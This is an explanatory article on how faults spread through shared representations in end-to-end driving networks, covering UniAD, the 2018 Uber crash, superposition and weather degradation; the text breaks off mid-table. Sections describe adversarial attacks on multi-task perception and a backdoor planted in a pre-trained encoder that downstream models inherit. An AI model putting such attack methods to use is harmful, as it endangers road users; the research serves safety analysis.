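# How faults spread through shared representations in end-to-end autonomous systems

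## What an end-to-end system shares inside

An autonomous system turns sensor readings into actions without a person guiding each one. Self-driving cars are the best-studied example, and robot arms are another. Engineers build the software in two main ways. In a *modular pipeline*, they build perception, prediction, planning and control separately, and these parts pass each other readable data such as lists of objects. In an *end-to-end system*, they train one whole network together to turn sensor data into a planned motion or directly into steering and braking. That network may or may not have named stages inside it.

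Definitions of "end-to-end" vary. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) applies the term to any system in which a neural network makes the main driving decisions, regardless of how many stages it is trained in. A narrower definition that requires joint training is more useful for studying how faults spread, because joint training lets the parts of a network come to depend on features that nobody specified.

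### One camera frame, two routes

Suppose a camera frame shows a cyclist drifting towards the car's lane. In a modular pipeline, a detector draws a box around the cyclist, labels it "bicycle" and estimates its position. A tracker links the box to boxes from earlier frames to estimate speed and heading. A predictor extends that motion a few seconds ahead, a planner picks a path that avoids the cyclist, and a controller turns the path into steering and braking. People specify the format of the data passed between modules, with fields for class, position and velocity. If the cyclist is glancing over her shoulder and the format has no field for glances, the planner never receives that information.

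In an end-to-end network the same frame first enters the *encoder*, the part that turns raw sensor data into internal features. Its output is the *shared representation*, a vector or grid of learned numbers. In driving it is often a grid laid over the ground as seen from above (the bird's-eye view, or BEV). Several later parts of the network, the *heads*, read this grid, and each produces one kind of output. In symbols:

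z = e(x), and y_k = h_k(z) for k = 1, …, K

Here x is the sensor data, e the encoder, z the shared representation, h_k one of K heads and y_k its output. One output is the planned path. The rest, such as detected objects or a map, are *auxiliary outputs*, readable results that the network produces alongside the path. The formula is a simplification, since in many real networks the heads also take input from one another.

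A recent research system, VeteranAD, fits this scheme closely. As Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Perception in Plan*, describe it, an encoder computes features from several camera images and converts them into a BEV grid. A set of vectors for the surrounding road users then gathers information from the grid by attention, an operation that lets one set of vectors draw on another in proportion to learned relevance. One small decoder turns the grid into a road map and another turns the road-user vectors into boxes, while the planner reads the image features, the grid and the road-user vectors together. Training minimises a single sum:

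L_total = λ₁L_BEV + λ₂L_agent + λ₃L_reg + λ₄L_cls

The terms penalise errors in the map, the boxes, the position of the path and the choice among candidate paths, and the λs set how much each counts. Training adjusts the *weights*, the network's stored numbers, to lower the whole sum, so several tasks shape the same encoder weights at once. The sum doesn't require the features used for the boxes to be separate from those used for the map, so the grid ends up holding whatever mixture of features gives a low total.

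### Three designs

The simplest end-to-end design maps pixels directly to a path, with no human-readable output in between. Many early networks worked this way, and *Fully Unified Motion Planning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) attributes their poor interpretability and training difficulties to the lack of auxiliary tasks. Such a network is *monolithic*, meaning it has no internal boundary at which engineers could specify, test or switch off one part separately.

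A second design keeps joint training but gives the network named stages. The standard example is UniAD (Unified Autonomous Driving), which Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, introduced and which the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls a conceptual turning point. Its encoder fuses the camera images into a BEV grid, B. Four modules and a planner follow, connected by *queries*, which are learned vectors that stand for things in the scene and collect information about them:

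- TrackFormer detects road users and follows them from frame to frame, with one query for each. An extra query represents the car itself.
- MapFormer does the same for the road. Its map has four categories, as Hu and colleagues specify: lanes, drivable area, dividers and pedestrian crossings.
- MotionFormer takes both sets of queries and predicts several possible paths for every road user, jointly, with the car's own query taking part in the interaction.
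- OccFormer predicts which cells of the grid will be occupied in the next moments, and by whom.
- The planner combines the car's query with a navigation command (left, right or straight on), consults B once more and outputs waypoints. A numerical step then pushes the waypoints away from cells that OccFormer marked as occupied.

The planner in a modular pipeline receives the object list, whereas UniAD's planner receives vectors. UniAD's boxes are used for training and for people to inspect. This design can help when tracking fails. Hu and colleagues report a case in which the tracker missed objects but the planned path stayed reasonable, presumably because the planner can draw on B directly. But because the planner doesn't receive the boxes, a correct-looking box is weak evidence about what reached it.

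The grid B reaches the planner by at least three routes: directly, through the car's own query, and through the occupancy map used in the final correction. If an encoder error removes a pedestrian from B, the pedestrian will probably be missing from the occupancy map too, and in that case the correction won't move the planned path away from them. Safety engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which several functions fail together because of a single cause.

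Do the named stages help? On nuScenes, a dataset of recorded drives, Hu and colleagues measured an average collision rate of 0.773 per cent for a planner with no intermediate tasks and 0.430 per cent with all of them. These are *open-loop* figures, which score a plan against recorded data. *Closed-loop* testing lets the system's actions change what it sees next, and the two can disagree badly. In a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, UniAD's larger version had an open-loop path error of 0.73 and succeeded on about 16 per cent of simulated routes, while one variant of an older method, TCP, had an error of 1.70 and succeeded on 30 per cent. (TCP had the benefit of learning from an expert's features.)

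Even open-loop results do not settle whether a planner benefits from many stages. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) presents UAD, a planner that drops UniAD's division into modules. UAD had a collision rate at three seconds of 0.43 per cent, compared with 0.71 per cent for UniAD, and ran 3.4 times as fast.

The third design is the *vision-language-action model*, which builds on a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) and outputs robot or vehicle actions. One example is Waymo's research model EMMA, whose layout Vanhoucke shows in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*. EMMA is a large multimodal model based on Google's Gemini. It takes camera images, along with text that gives the route command and the car's recent motion, and outputs future waypoints. EMMA shares more than UniAD does, because it also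 uses features for driving that it first learned for language and general images.

### What the companies say they run

Waymo has published the most. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose parts pass learned vectors to one another, with a training signal that flows through the whole model. The model also produces compact readable structures such as objects and road elements. Two encoders feed a "World Decoder", which predicts other road users' behaviour and generates maps and trajectories. One encoder fuses camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data, and the other is a vision-language model. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows the same layout. The cars run smaller models, which Waymo trains to imitate the large model and designs to mirror its structure.

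That is closest to the staged design, with a vision-language model attached. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls such models too slow for real-time control and weak in spatial awareness. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov gave the example of an object appearing from behind a parked car, where "milliseconds really matter". The company also rejects "pure" end-to-end driving as a black box and adds a *runtime monitor*, a component that checks during operation whether the main system can be trusted.

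Less is public about Tesla's system. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has described the Full Self-Driving software as an end-to-end network that uses only cameras, according to *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026). The trade outlet Teslarati reports that Tesla has built tools to make the network interpretable, including one that reconstructs the scene in 3D within milliseconds. The network may therefore do more than map pixels directly to a path. It is not public whether the planned path depends on these interpretable outputs or whether Tesla's tools only produce them on the side.

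Wayve, a British company that supplies driving software to carmakers, also describes its system as end-to-end. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, its chief executive, Alex Kendall, spoke of spreading costs over "one large intelligence" that adapts to each customer's application. His remark shows that Wayve favors sharing, but it doesn't show which stages, if any, the network in the cars contains.

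### Why engineers share features

One reason to share a representation is to save computation. A car with K separate networks runs K encoders for every frame, while a car with a shared representation runs one. If the encoder takes C units of computation and each head takes c, the total falls from K(C + c) to C + Kc, a large saving when C is much bigger than c. In *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) attribute much of the efficiency of end-to-end driving to shared backbones (another name for shared encoders). Waymo also argues that a tangle of specialised modules becomes too hard to maintain as the system grows.

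The other part is information. *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving* reprints a post in which Elluswamy calls the interface between perception, prediction and planning "ill-defined". He means that nobody knows how to write down everything a planner might need. He has given the example of animals on the road, where engineers would find it hard to hand-code the difference between those about to cross and those that will stay put. A learned interface can carry such cues without anyone naming them, as long as they help lower the training loss.

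Improvements also spread through a shared encoder. *Visual Point Cloud Forecasting enables Scalable Autonomous Driving* (2023) changed UniAD's pre-training, using a method called ViDAR, and detection, tracking, mapping, motion forecasting, occupancy prediction and planning all improved. *UniLION* (2025) draws all these outputs from a single set of BEV features. Because the six tasks depend on shared features, one change could also make them all worse.

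Sharing does not automatically improve performance, as UniAD's ablation table (results with parts of the system removed) shows. When Hu and colleagues simply attached separate heads to one encoder, motion forecasting, occupancy prediction and planning each came out worse than in a network trained for that task alone. The planner's collision rate was 0.941 per cent, against 0.773 for the planner by itself. Machine-learning researchers call this *negative transfer*. The table gives no spread over repeated training runs, so the smaller gaps may be noise, but all three results favour the single-task networks. Sharing gave an advantage only once queries organised what each module reads.

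### A readable pipeline passes on errors too

Errors also spread through modular pipelines, and the best-documented case was fatal. Atakishiyev and colleagues note that engineers can locate the origin of an error more easily in a modular pipeline than in an end-to-end system, but that such errors still travel forward and accumulate.

On the evening of 18 March 2018 a test car of Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US accident investigators reconstructed the last seconds in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The sensors picked her up 5.6 seconds before impact, at a speed of about 44 miles per hour. What followed was a run of changing labels:

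| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | static |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | static, or along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | other | static, partly in the car's way |
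| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its way |

The crucial rule was that the predictor stopped using an object's earlier positions whenever the classifier changed its label. The software therefore repeatedly treated a person moving steadily across the road as a new object with no history. It also assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it treated them as stationary. The design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

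The software did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in to guard against false alarms. After the delay, it planned only a gentle slowdown, because avoiding the collision would have taken harder braking than the design allowed.

The NTSB named the operator, not the prediction rule, as the probable cause. She was looking at her phone and would likely have had time to react. The NTSB also listed Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor, and Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. The discarded history was therefore one of several failures that led to the crash, and avoiding others could have prevented it.

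The case does illustrate the three terms safety engineers use for such a chain. A *fault* is the cause, here the rule that discarded the history. An *error* is the wrong internal state the fault produces, here a moving woman represented as a static object. A *failure* is the wrong behaviour that others can observe, here the car driving on. Each part did what its designers had specified, and the system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

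Investigators could follow the chain because the interface was readable. The logs recorded a label and a predicted path for each moment, and the design documents gave the rule that connected them. Uber could therefore fix the rule after the crash, changing the software to keep an object's history when its label changed. If the same confusion had arisen inside a BEV grid, the log would have contained thousands of numbers changing from frame to frame, with no "bicycle" label and no line of code to correct.

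Established safety analysis methods also depend on named parts. *Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) is a table of the ways each part can fail, with the effect and risk score of each failure. A *fault tree* is a diagram that shows how combinations of simpler events can cause an unwanted event.

Boundaries also matter in operation. *Graceful degradation* means losing performance or functions gradually and predictably under a fault, with the critical functions kept longest. For example, a car that can no longer recognise traffic lights might keep detecting obstacles long enough to reach a *minimal risk condition*, the stable stopped state a vehicle should enter when it cannot continue its trip. This is easier to arrange when the two abilities use separate internal representations.

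### Where a fault gets in

The network with its weights θ written out is y_k = h_k(e(x; θ); θ). A fault can start in the input x, the stored values of θ, or the training that produced those values.

Faults in x include a dirty lens, a dead camera and *out-of-distribution inputs*, which are unlike those the network was trained on and can occur even when every sensor works perfectly. Some faults are deliberate attacks. In *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline*, Curran, Liu and colleagues (2024) distinguish attacks that alter the surroundings, such as marks on the road that mislead lane detection, from attacks on the sensor itself, such as laser pulses that make objects appear in or vanish from lidar data. They also criticize most studies for showing that detection fails without establishing whether the car would then do anything dangerous.

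The stored weights can change unintentionally after training. Atakishiyev and colleagues list ageing, defects and poor maintenance among the causes of random hardware faults during a car's working life. If such a fault flips a bit in the memory that holds an encoder weight, the network computes slightly or wildly different features from a good image. Faults inside the system are not always clearly separate from faults in its input. Curran and colleagues describe an attack in which malicious firmware altered sensor data as it passed through the computer of Apollo, an open-source driving system, and caused emergency braking or collisions.

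Faults that enter during training are the least visible. Atakishiyev and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, point out that two training runs on the same data can produce different networks, and that the data may miss safety-critical situations. Developers also retrain often; Waymo describes a continuous cycle of collecting drives, retraining and validating. A bad feature learned in training reaches every car in the fleet with the update, whereas a smeared lens affects one car until someone wipes it, and a flipped bit usually lasts only until the computer reloads its weights. Hardware checks won't flag the bad feature, because the weights are the ones the developers meant to install.

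## How one wrong feature harms several functions

When a fault changes the shared representation, every head receives the same wrong values. But each head weights those values differently, so a single error can make one output badly wrong, shift a second slightly and leave a third unchanged. For small errors, the derivative of each output with respect to the representation approximates the effect on that output.

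### The sensitivity rule

Let z be the representation the network should have computed for a frame, and z + Δz the one it did compute. Head k then outputs h_k(z + Δz) where it should have output h_k(z). If the head is smooth and Δz is small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives the difference:

Δy_k = h_k(z + Δz) − h_k(z) ≈ J_k Δz

J_k is the head's *sensitivity matrix*, or Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number in the output changes as the j-th number in z changes. The expansion drops terms that grow with the square of Δz, so the rule becomes less accurate as the error grows.

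If a head outputs a single number, J_k has only one row. Call it g_k. The output then changes by

g_k · Δz = |g_k| |Δz| cos θ

where θ is the angle between the error and g_k. The size of the error therefore only puts a ceiling on the damage. An error at right angles to g_k doesn't move output k at all, to first order.

Take a made-up car whose representation has just two numbers, and a frame with a pedestrian ahead for which z = (1.0, 0.5). Three heads read it:

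- The pedestrian score is z₁ + 0.2z₂, and the car registers a pedestrian if the score reaches 0.8.
- The estimated distance is 40 − 20z₁ metres.
- The braking signal is 0.5z₁ + 0.2z₂, and the car brakes if the signal reaches 0.5.

| Error in z | Pedestrian score | Distance | Braking signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.10 | 20 m | 0.60 |
| z₁ lower by 0.4 | 0.70 (missed) | 28 m | 0.40 (no braking) |
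| z₂ lower by 0.4 | 1.02 | 20 m | 0.52 |
| z₁ lower by 0.25 | 0.85 | 25 m | 0.475 (no braking) |
| z₁ lower by 0.2, z₂ higher by 0.5 | 1.00 | 24 m | 0.60 |

Taking 0.4 off z₁ makes the car miss the pedestrian, overstate the distance by 8 metres and cancel the braking. Taking 0.4 off z₂ crosses no threshold. The heads' rows are (1, 0.2), (−20, 0) and (0.5, 0.2), so all of them depend mainly on z₁. (These heads are linear, which makes the rule exact here. Real heads aren't.)

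Reducing z₁ by 0.25 is in one way worse than reducing it by 0.4. The car still detects the pedestrian but doesn't brake, so an engineer watching the detections would see nothing wrong. The largest error, in the bottom row of the table, has a length of about 0.54 but doesn't change the braking signal, because its two components cancel in the braking head.

The rule also predicts that damage between two heads will usually be lopsided. If an error points along g₁, the direction in which head 1 is most sensitive, output 2 changes by (g₁ · g₂)/|g₁|² times as much as output 1. If the error points along g₂, output 1 changes by (g₁ · g₂)/|g₂|² times as much as output 2. The two ratios usually differ because their denominators do. In the made-up car, an error in the direction that most affects the pedestrian score changes the braking signal about half as much as the score. An error in the direction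 that most affects the braking signal changes the pedestrian score almost twice as much as the signal. Whether these changes cause harm still depends on how close each output was to its threshold.

In many networks a head also reads another head's output. If the planner computes y_p = h_p(z, y_m), where y_m comes from a map or tracking head, its total change is

Δy_p ≈ (∂h_p/∂z + (∂h_p/∂y_m) J_m) Δz

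The error reaches the planner by two paths, and the effects add, so they may reinforce each other or partly cancel. A fault in the encoder corrupts both paths, but an error inside the tracker leaves the shared representation z intact, which may be why UniAD's planner tolerated missed objects.

### More features than dimensions

The made-up car has two numbers in its representation, and we haven't yet considered what they stand for. In a real network, each number usually doesn't stand for just one thing, such as "pedestrian" or "wet road", though it would help safety engineers if it did. One explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

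"Feature" has a slightly different sense here. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what networks compute inside, use it for a property of the input, such as the presence of a dog's snout. On their usual picture the network represents each feature as a direction, and the internal vector is a weighted sum of directions:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

Here f_i measures how strongly feature i is present, w_i is its direction, and h has m numbers. If d is greater than m, the directions can't all be at right angles to one another.

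In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Rare features seldom occur together, so their representations can overlap, and a nonlinear step can then correct the small errors this causes.

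The overlap causes what researchers call interference. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and cos 72° is about 0.31. A fault that adds one unit along a single feature's direction therefore also adds 0.31 of a unit to the reading of each neighbour. If the two features on the far side are present, the fault subtracts 0.81 of a unit from each of them, so all five readings change.

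Rearranging the directions can't remove the overlap. For directions of length one, the squared overlaps must add up to at least d(d − m)/m. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes this bound from older mathematics. The pentagon's squared overlaps add up to exactly this minimum, 7.5. In wide layers, each individual overlap can be small, because a space with many dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles.

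The clean-up step relies on features being rare, and it can fail badly when they aren't. Shi and colleagues give an example with three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart in two dimensions. If only one feature is present, the network can recover it perfectly. If all three are present with equal strength, their directions sum to zero, and the internal vector is identical to the one for an empty input, so no later part of the network can distinguish the two. A driving encoder has far more dimensions, so its features are unlikely to cancel this exactly, but clean-up is hardest for inputs such as unusually crowded scenes.

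Checking which neurons (roughly, the individual numbers in the internal vector) changed may not show engineers which function is affected, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that this is unavoidable once features outnumber neurons. It can also happen without superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of rotating two perpendicular features by 45 degrees. Both neurons then respond to both features, yet the features don't interfere, and rotating back recovers everything.

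Even the right directions may have no useful name. Elhage and colleagues avoid defining features as concepts people understand, since a network might find a real regularity that nobody has described. They tentatively define them as properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. Some features aren't single directions. Shi and colleagues describe earlier work in which language models represented days of the week and months as circles in a plane, although researchers dispute what the circles mean. In a driving network, a direction might stand for something like "upright edges near the kerb in low light". This would help the detector, the distance estimate and the planner by different amounts, so a fault along it wouldn't be a fault in any one function on the engineers' list.

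Most of the evidence on whether overlapping features make networks easier to break comes from *adversarial attacks*, in which someone computes a small change to the input that makes the output wrong. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) explains the vulnerability as many small effects adding up. Suppose 100 features each overlap a target feature by 0.05, and an attacker pushes each of them by 0.1 in the harmful direction. The target then moves by 0.5, five times as far as any single push. In the paper's toy networks, vulnerability rose as features became rarer and superposition increased, except for a dip where the features were arranged in opposite pairs.

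*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) extends this to small image classifiers and concludes that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but does not claim that it is necessary. Shi and colleagues report that in one of its controls, where the network had as many dimensions as classes, the learned directions were at right angles and all of a thousand attempted attacks failed. The results in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) fit less well. It estimated how many features a network effectively uses, and in some settings that number rose as training made the network more robust. Shi and colleagues consider it unresolved how much superposition contributes to the weakness of ordinary deep networks. Elhage and colleagues were equally cautious about generalising from their toy models.

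The sensitivity rule holds whether or not feature directions overlap, because an error along one direction will harm any two heads that read it. If directions do overlap, as in superposition, the error would also harm functions that share no feature.

### Attacking one output of a driving network

Sobh, Hamed and colleagues (2021) made an early measurement of this kind of damage in *Adversarial Attacks on Multi-task Visual Perception for Autonomous Driving*. Their network, derived from a perception model called OmniDet, processes images from the fisheye cameras around a car. One encoder, a ResNet18 (a fairly small standard image network), feeds four heads, which estimate distance, label each pixel by category (*segmentation*), mark moving pixels, and detect objects such as pedestrians and traffic lights.

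The team drew 100 random images from the test set, attacked one head at a time over 50 steps, and recorded the effect on the other three. In a white-box attack, they used the network's gradients to choose each change. In a black-box attack, they had no gradients, so they tried 25 slightly different noisy versions of the image at each step and moved towards those that worked best. In *targeted* attacks, they aimed for a particular wrong answer. For distance, they tried to make near pixels look far away.

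The targeted white-box attacks gave these results:

| Head under attack | Distance error | Segmentation | Motion | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.288 | −40% | −4.4% | −38.9% |
| Segmentation | 0.017 | −32.0% | −4.0% | −21.3% |
| Motion | 0.010 | −2.4% | −14.7% | −7.1% |
| Detection | 0.018 | −15.0% | −3.0% | −71.9% |

The percentages are changes from the score on clean images. The distance column seems to measure how far the output moved from the network's own output on clean images, since the paper lists the error on those images as zero.

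An attack meant only to distort distances also cut the segmentation score by about two fifths and the detection score by nearly as much. An attack on detection lowered the detection score by 71.9 per cent but shifted the distances by only 0.018, about a sixteenth of the shift caused by the distance attack. The sensitivity rule predicts this kind of asymmetry, but the experiment didn't measure the heads' sensitivities, so it can't confirm the cause.

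The distance attack even hurt segmentation more than the targeted segmentation attack did. That comparison slightly overstates the distance attack's relative strength, because the segmentation attack tried only to erase vehicles or road. An untargeted attack, which could cause any error, cut segmentation performance by 86.8 per cent. Sobh and colleagues note that the effects depend on the attack settings, so the rows don't compare disturbances of equal strength.

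The attacks did little harm to the motion head because it compares encoder features from the current and previous images, and the attacks altered only one of those images, leaving half of its input clean. This protection came from the setup and would probably be lost with a dirty lens, which spoils both images, or a damaged encoder weight, which spoils the features of both.

A black-box attack can do more harm to other functions than to the one it targets. An attack targeting motion cut motion performance by 13.9 per cent, segmentation by 24.6 per cent and detection by 34.7 per cent. This may be because black-box attacks need larger and more widespread changes to the image.

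The team tried to defend against the attacks by blurring each attacked image slightly before passing it to the network. Like the attacks, a repair applied before a shared encoder affects every head, and it may not suit them all. After the untargeted attack on segmentation, blurring reduced the loss in that head from 86.8 to 14.2 per cent. But blurring clean images lowered the detection score by 34.3 per cent and the segmentation score by only 4.4 per cent. Under the untargeted attack on distance, detection lost 13.4 per cent without the defence and 25.5 per cent with it.

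These figures come from an attack that searched for a harmful direction, so they are weak evidence of how often natural faults, which arise without such a search, would cause the same damage. The network also had no planner, so the experiment couldn't show what a car would have done.

### How much of the damage comes from sharing

Sobh and colleagues tested only one network with a shared encoder. Separately trained networks might have made errors too, since an image change that causes errors in one network often causes them in another. Separating the effect of sharing from this tendency requires comparing networks that share different amounts.

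*Multi-Task Models Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much an attack on one task damages others. (This is a different group from the one behind VeteranAD.) The study used photographs of indoor scenes and three tasks: segmentation, depth, and surface normals (the direction each surface faces). Six of its models ranged from fully separate networks to one in which the tasks shared all five blocks of the backbone. For each attack, the study divided the average damage to the other two tasks by the damage to the task under attack. A ratio of 0 means the other tasks were undamaged, and 1 means they were damaged as much as the target, on average.

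| Task under attack | Nothing shared | Everything shared |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| Surface normals | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Depth | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The ratio rose with sharing for every task. It grew 23-fold for attacks on segmentation, partly because it started close to zero, and less than twofold for attacks on depth. None of the ratios was exactly zero even with separate networks, so separating the networks doesn't remove the problem entirely.

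This is better evidence that sharing matters than the driving experiment, with two reservations. First, the fully shared model had about 21 million parameters and the separate networks had 64 million, so they differed in size as well as in sharing. Second, total damage wasn't always higher in the shared network. On a second indoor dataset with five tasks, a standard attack on surface normals caused average damage across the tasks of 23 per cent in the separate networks and 78 per cent in the shared one, but attacks on segmentation and depth did slightly less damage on average to the shared network.

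Training on attacked images considerably reduced the harm from attacks. In the fully shared model on the first dataset, a depth attack had worsened performance by an average of 106 per cent (the figure can exceed 100 because errors can more than double). After such training, the figure fell to between 13 and 26 per cent, depending on which attacks the training had used. Zhang and colleagues describe sharing as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but this training seems to make the trade-off less severe.

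### Do extra tasks protect a network?

*Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (Mao, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) argues nearly the opposite, that learning several tasks makes a network harder to fool, and supports this with a theoretical argument and experiments.

In this argument, an attacker changes the pixels slightly to raise the average loss over M tasks. To first order, the attacker's success depends on the length of the average gradient, (r₁ + … + r_M)/M, where r_c is the gradient of task c's loss with respect to the pixels. If the gradients are independent, with zero mean and equal variance, they partly cancel and the length of the average shrinks like 1/√M, so four such tasks would have half the vulnerability of one.

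Correlation between the tasks weakens the effect. If every pair of gradients has the same correlation ρ, the formula of Mao and colleagues simplifies to

vulnerability ∝ √((1 + (M − 1)ρ)/M)

With four tasks and ρ = 0.5, this gives 0.79 of the single-task value, compared with 0.5 for independent tasks. Adding more tasks at the same ρ never brings it below √0.5, or about 0.71. A shared encoder is one source of correlation, because every task's gradient passes back through it to reach the pixels.

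Mao and colleagues trained each of 11 vision tasks on indoor images together with each of the other ten. Of the 110 two-task models, 90 withstood an attack on their main task better than a network trained on that task alone. The average relative gain was 10.23 per cent.

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, repeated the study with 935 models and a wider range of attacks. They confirmed the gain when the attack limited the overall size of the change to the image (l₂), but found it unreliable when the attack limited the largest change to any one pixel (l∞), when attacks were stronger, and when networks were larger. When they attacked one task in models built on two larger encoders, 80 per cent of the multi-task models were more vulnerable than their single-task counterparts. Attack strength may explain part of the disagreement, because Mao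 and colleagues ran their 110-model experiment with a pixel limit of 4 steps out of 255, and Ghamizi and colleagues found no reliable gain above that limit.

They argue that the fragility of each task matters more than the number of tasks. Their bound on how much an added task can increase vulnerability depends on the new task's gradient and the largest gradient among the existing tasks. In the combinations they plot, adding segmentation caused most of the increase. Attacks that adapt to the task weights in the training loss removed the benefit of choosing those weights better, but choosing less fragile companion tasks still worked.

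Later work supports that narrower claim. *GAT* (Guided Adversarial Training, 2023) adds auxiliary tasks while training on attacked images, and reports raising a robustness score on a medical imaging dataset from 50 to 83 per cent. Extra tasks can therefore improve robustness if developers choose them carefully and train the model against attacks.

This dispute is mostly about how well a task withstands an attack on itself, which is what Mao and colleagues measured in their 110-model experiment. Common-cause failure depends on how the attack affects other tasks, which the experiment didn't measure. Mao and colleagues do suggest that if an attacker fools either classification or depth estimation in a car, "the other can still be relied on to prevent accidents". But when Sobh and colleagues attacked distance estimation, the detector's score also fell by 38.9 per cent, which is evidence against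 that suggestion. A network may be harder to fool on each task and still fail at several of them together when an attack succeeds.

The theory also covers only disturbances to the input pixels, so gradients that cancel do not protect against a fault in the encoder's stored weights.

### Backdoors inherited from an encoder

Developers often start from an encoder that somebody else trained, and vision-language-action models are built this way almost by definition. A *backdoor* in that encoder can also carry one wrong feature to many functions. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone trains into a network and later triggers with a chosen pattern in the input, such as a small patch in the corner of an image.

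Jia, Liu and Gong showed in *BadEncoder* (2021) that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a pre-trained image encoder, and that classifiers others build on it for different tasks inherit the backdoor, even if their own training data is clean. The classifiers kept their accuracy on ordinary images, so a normal accuracy test would not have exposed the backdoor. The experiments tested image classifiers, so they don't show how reliably such a backdoor would survive further joint training of a whole driving network.

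## From degraded sensors to a wrong plan

Cars encounter snow, glare and broken cameras far more often than disturbances an attacker has chosen to cause harm. These conditions alter the sensor data, which changes the shared representation and therefore the planned path. If the car follows that path, it also changes what its cameras record next.

### One snowy frame

Suppose UniAD is driving through heavy snow towards a parked van. Flakes hide parts of the van and lower the contrast of the rest. The encoder computes its features from these pixels, so the BEV grid cells where the van stands hold different values than they would on a clear day. A detection score that would have been 0.95 might now be 0.6. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, describe this as a flattening of the output probabilities. The planner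 uses the same altered cells, and may plan a path that passes too close to the van or swerves around empty space.

Fang and colleagues measured the effect on the path by adding severe artificial snow to nuScenes images and running several end-to-end planners on them. *Path error* is the average distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took. The *collision rate* is the share of plans that would have hit something at its recorded position. Both are open-loop scores, averaged over plans one, two and three seconds long.

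| Model | Path error, clear | Path error, snow | Collisions, clear | Collisions, snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 3.28 m | 7.69 m | 1.61% | 6.58% |
| UniAD | 0.94 m | 1.18 m | 0.29% | 0.97% |
| DistillDrive | 0.58 m | 0.97 m | 0.07% | 0.44% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.57 m | 1.03 m | 0.08% | 0.40% |
| CoIRL-AD | 0.63 m | 0.64 m | 0.18% | 0.53% |

ST-P3, an older network that marks vehicles and pedestrians as regions on a BEV grid, did badly on both path error and collision rate. UniAD's collision rate more than tripled and CoIRL-AD's nearly tripled, although their path errors rose by only a quarter and one centimetre, respectively.

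The same weather can also affect two networks very differently. Severe fog raised UniAD's collision rate from 0.29 to 0.32 per cent and ST-P3's from 1.61 to 5.38 per cent.

The two networks differ even more when a camera fails completely. A University of Waterloo thesis, *Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation*, tested both under 24 conditions covering weather, lighting, image distortions and sensor failures. When cameras failed, UniAD detected nothing, while ST-P3 produced noisy detections of objects that weren't there. An empty scene gives a planner no reason to brake, and UniAD's final correction step can't help in that case. Hallucinated objects could make a planner brake or swerve unnecessarily, which is also dangerous. The thesis concludes that each architecture needs its own safety measures.

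To compare conditions, the thesis defines a metric called *Total Risk*, which combines the time-to-incident severity, distance severity and impact severity of incidents. A fast collision half a second ahead should therefore count for more than a slow scrape three seconds ahead, whereas a plain collision rate counts them equally. The thesis then measures how much a condition changes Total Risk relative to normal driving, and trains a predictor to estimate that change from the network's auxiliary outputs.

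### Low path error, more collisions

The gap between path error and collisions appears in more than one test. In *RoboDriveVLM*, Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) ran UniAD and VAD, another camera-based end-to-end planner, on 5,689 frames under six kinds of image corruption. They averaged each result over three levels of severity.

| Model and condition | Path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD, clear | 0.66 m | 0.13% |
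| UniAD, fog | 0.81 m | 0.56% |
| UniAD, snow | 1.05 m | 0.69% |
| UniAD, motion blur | 1.18 m | 1.18% |
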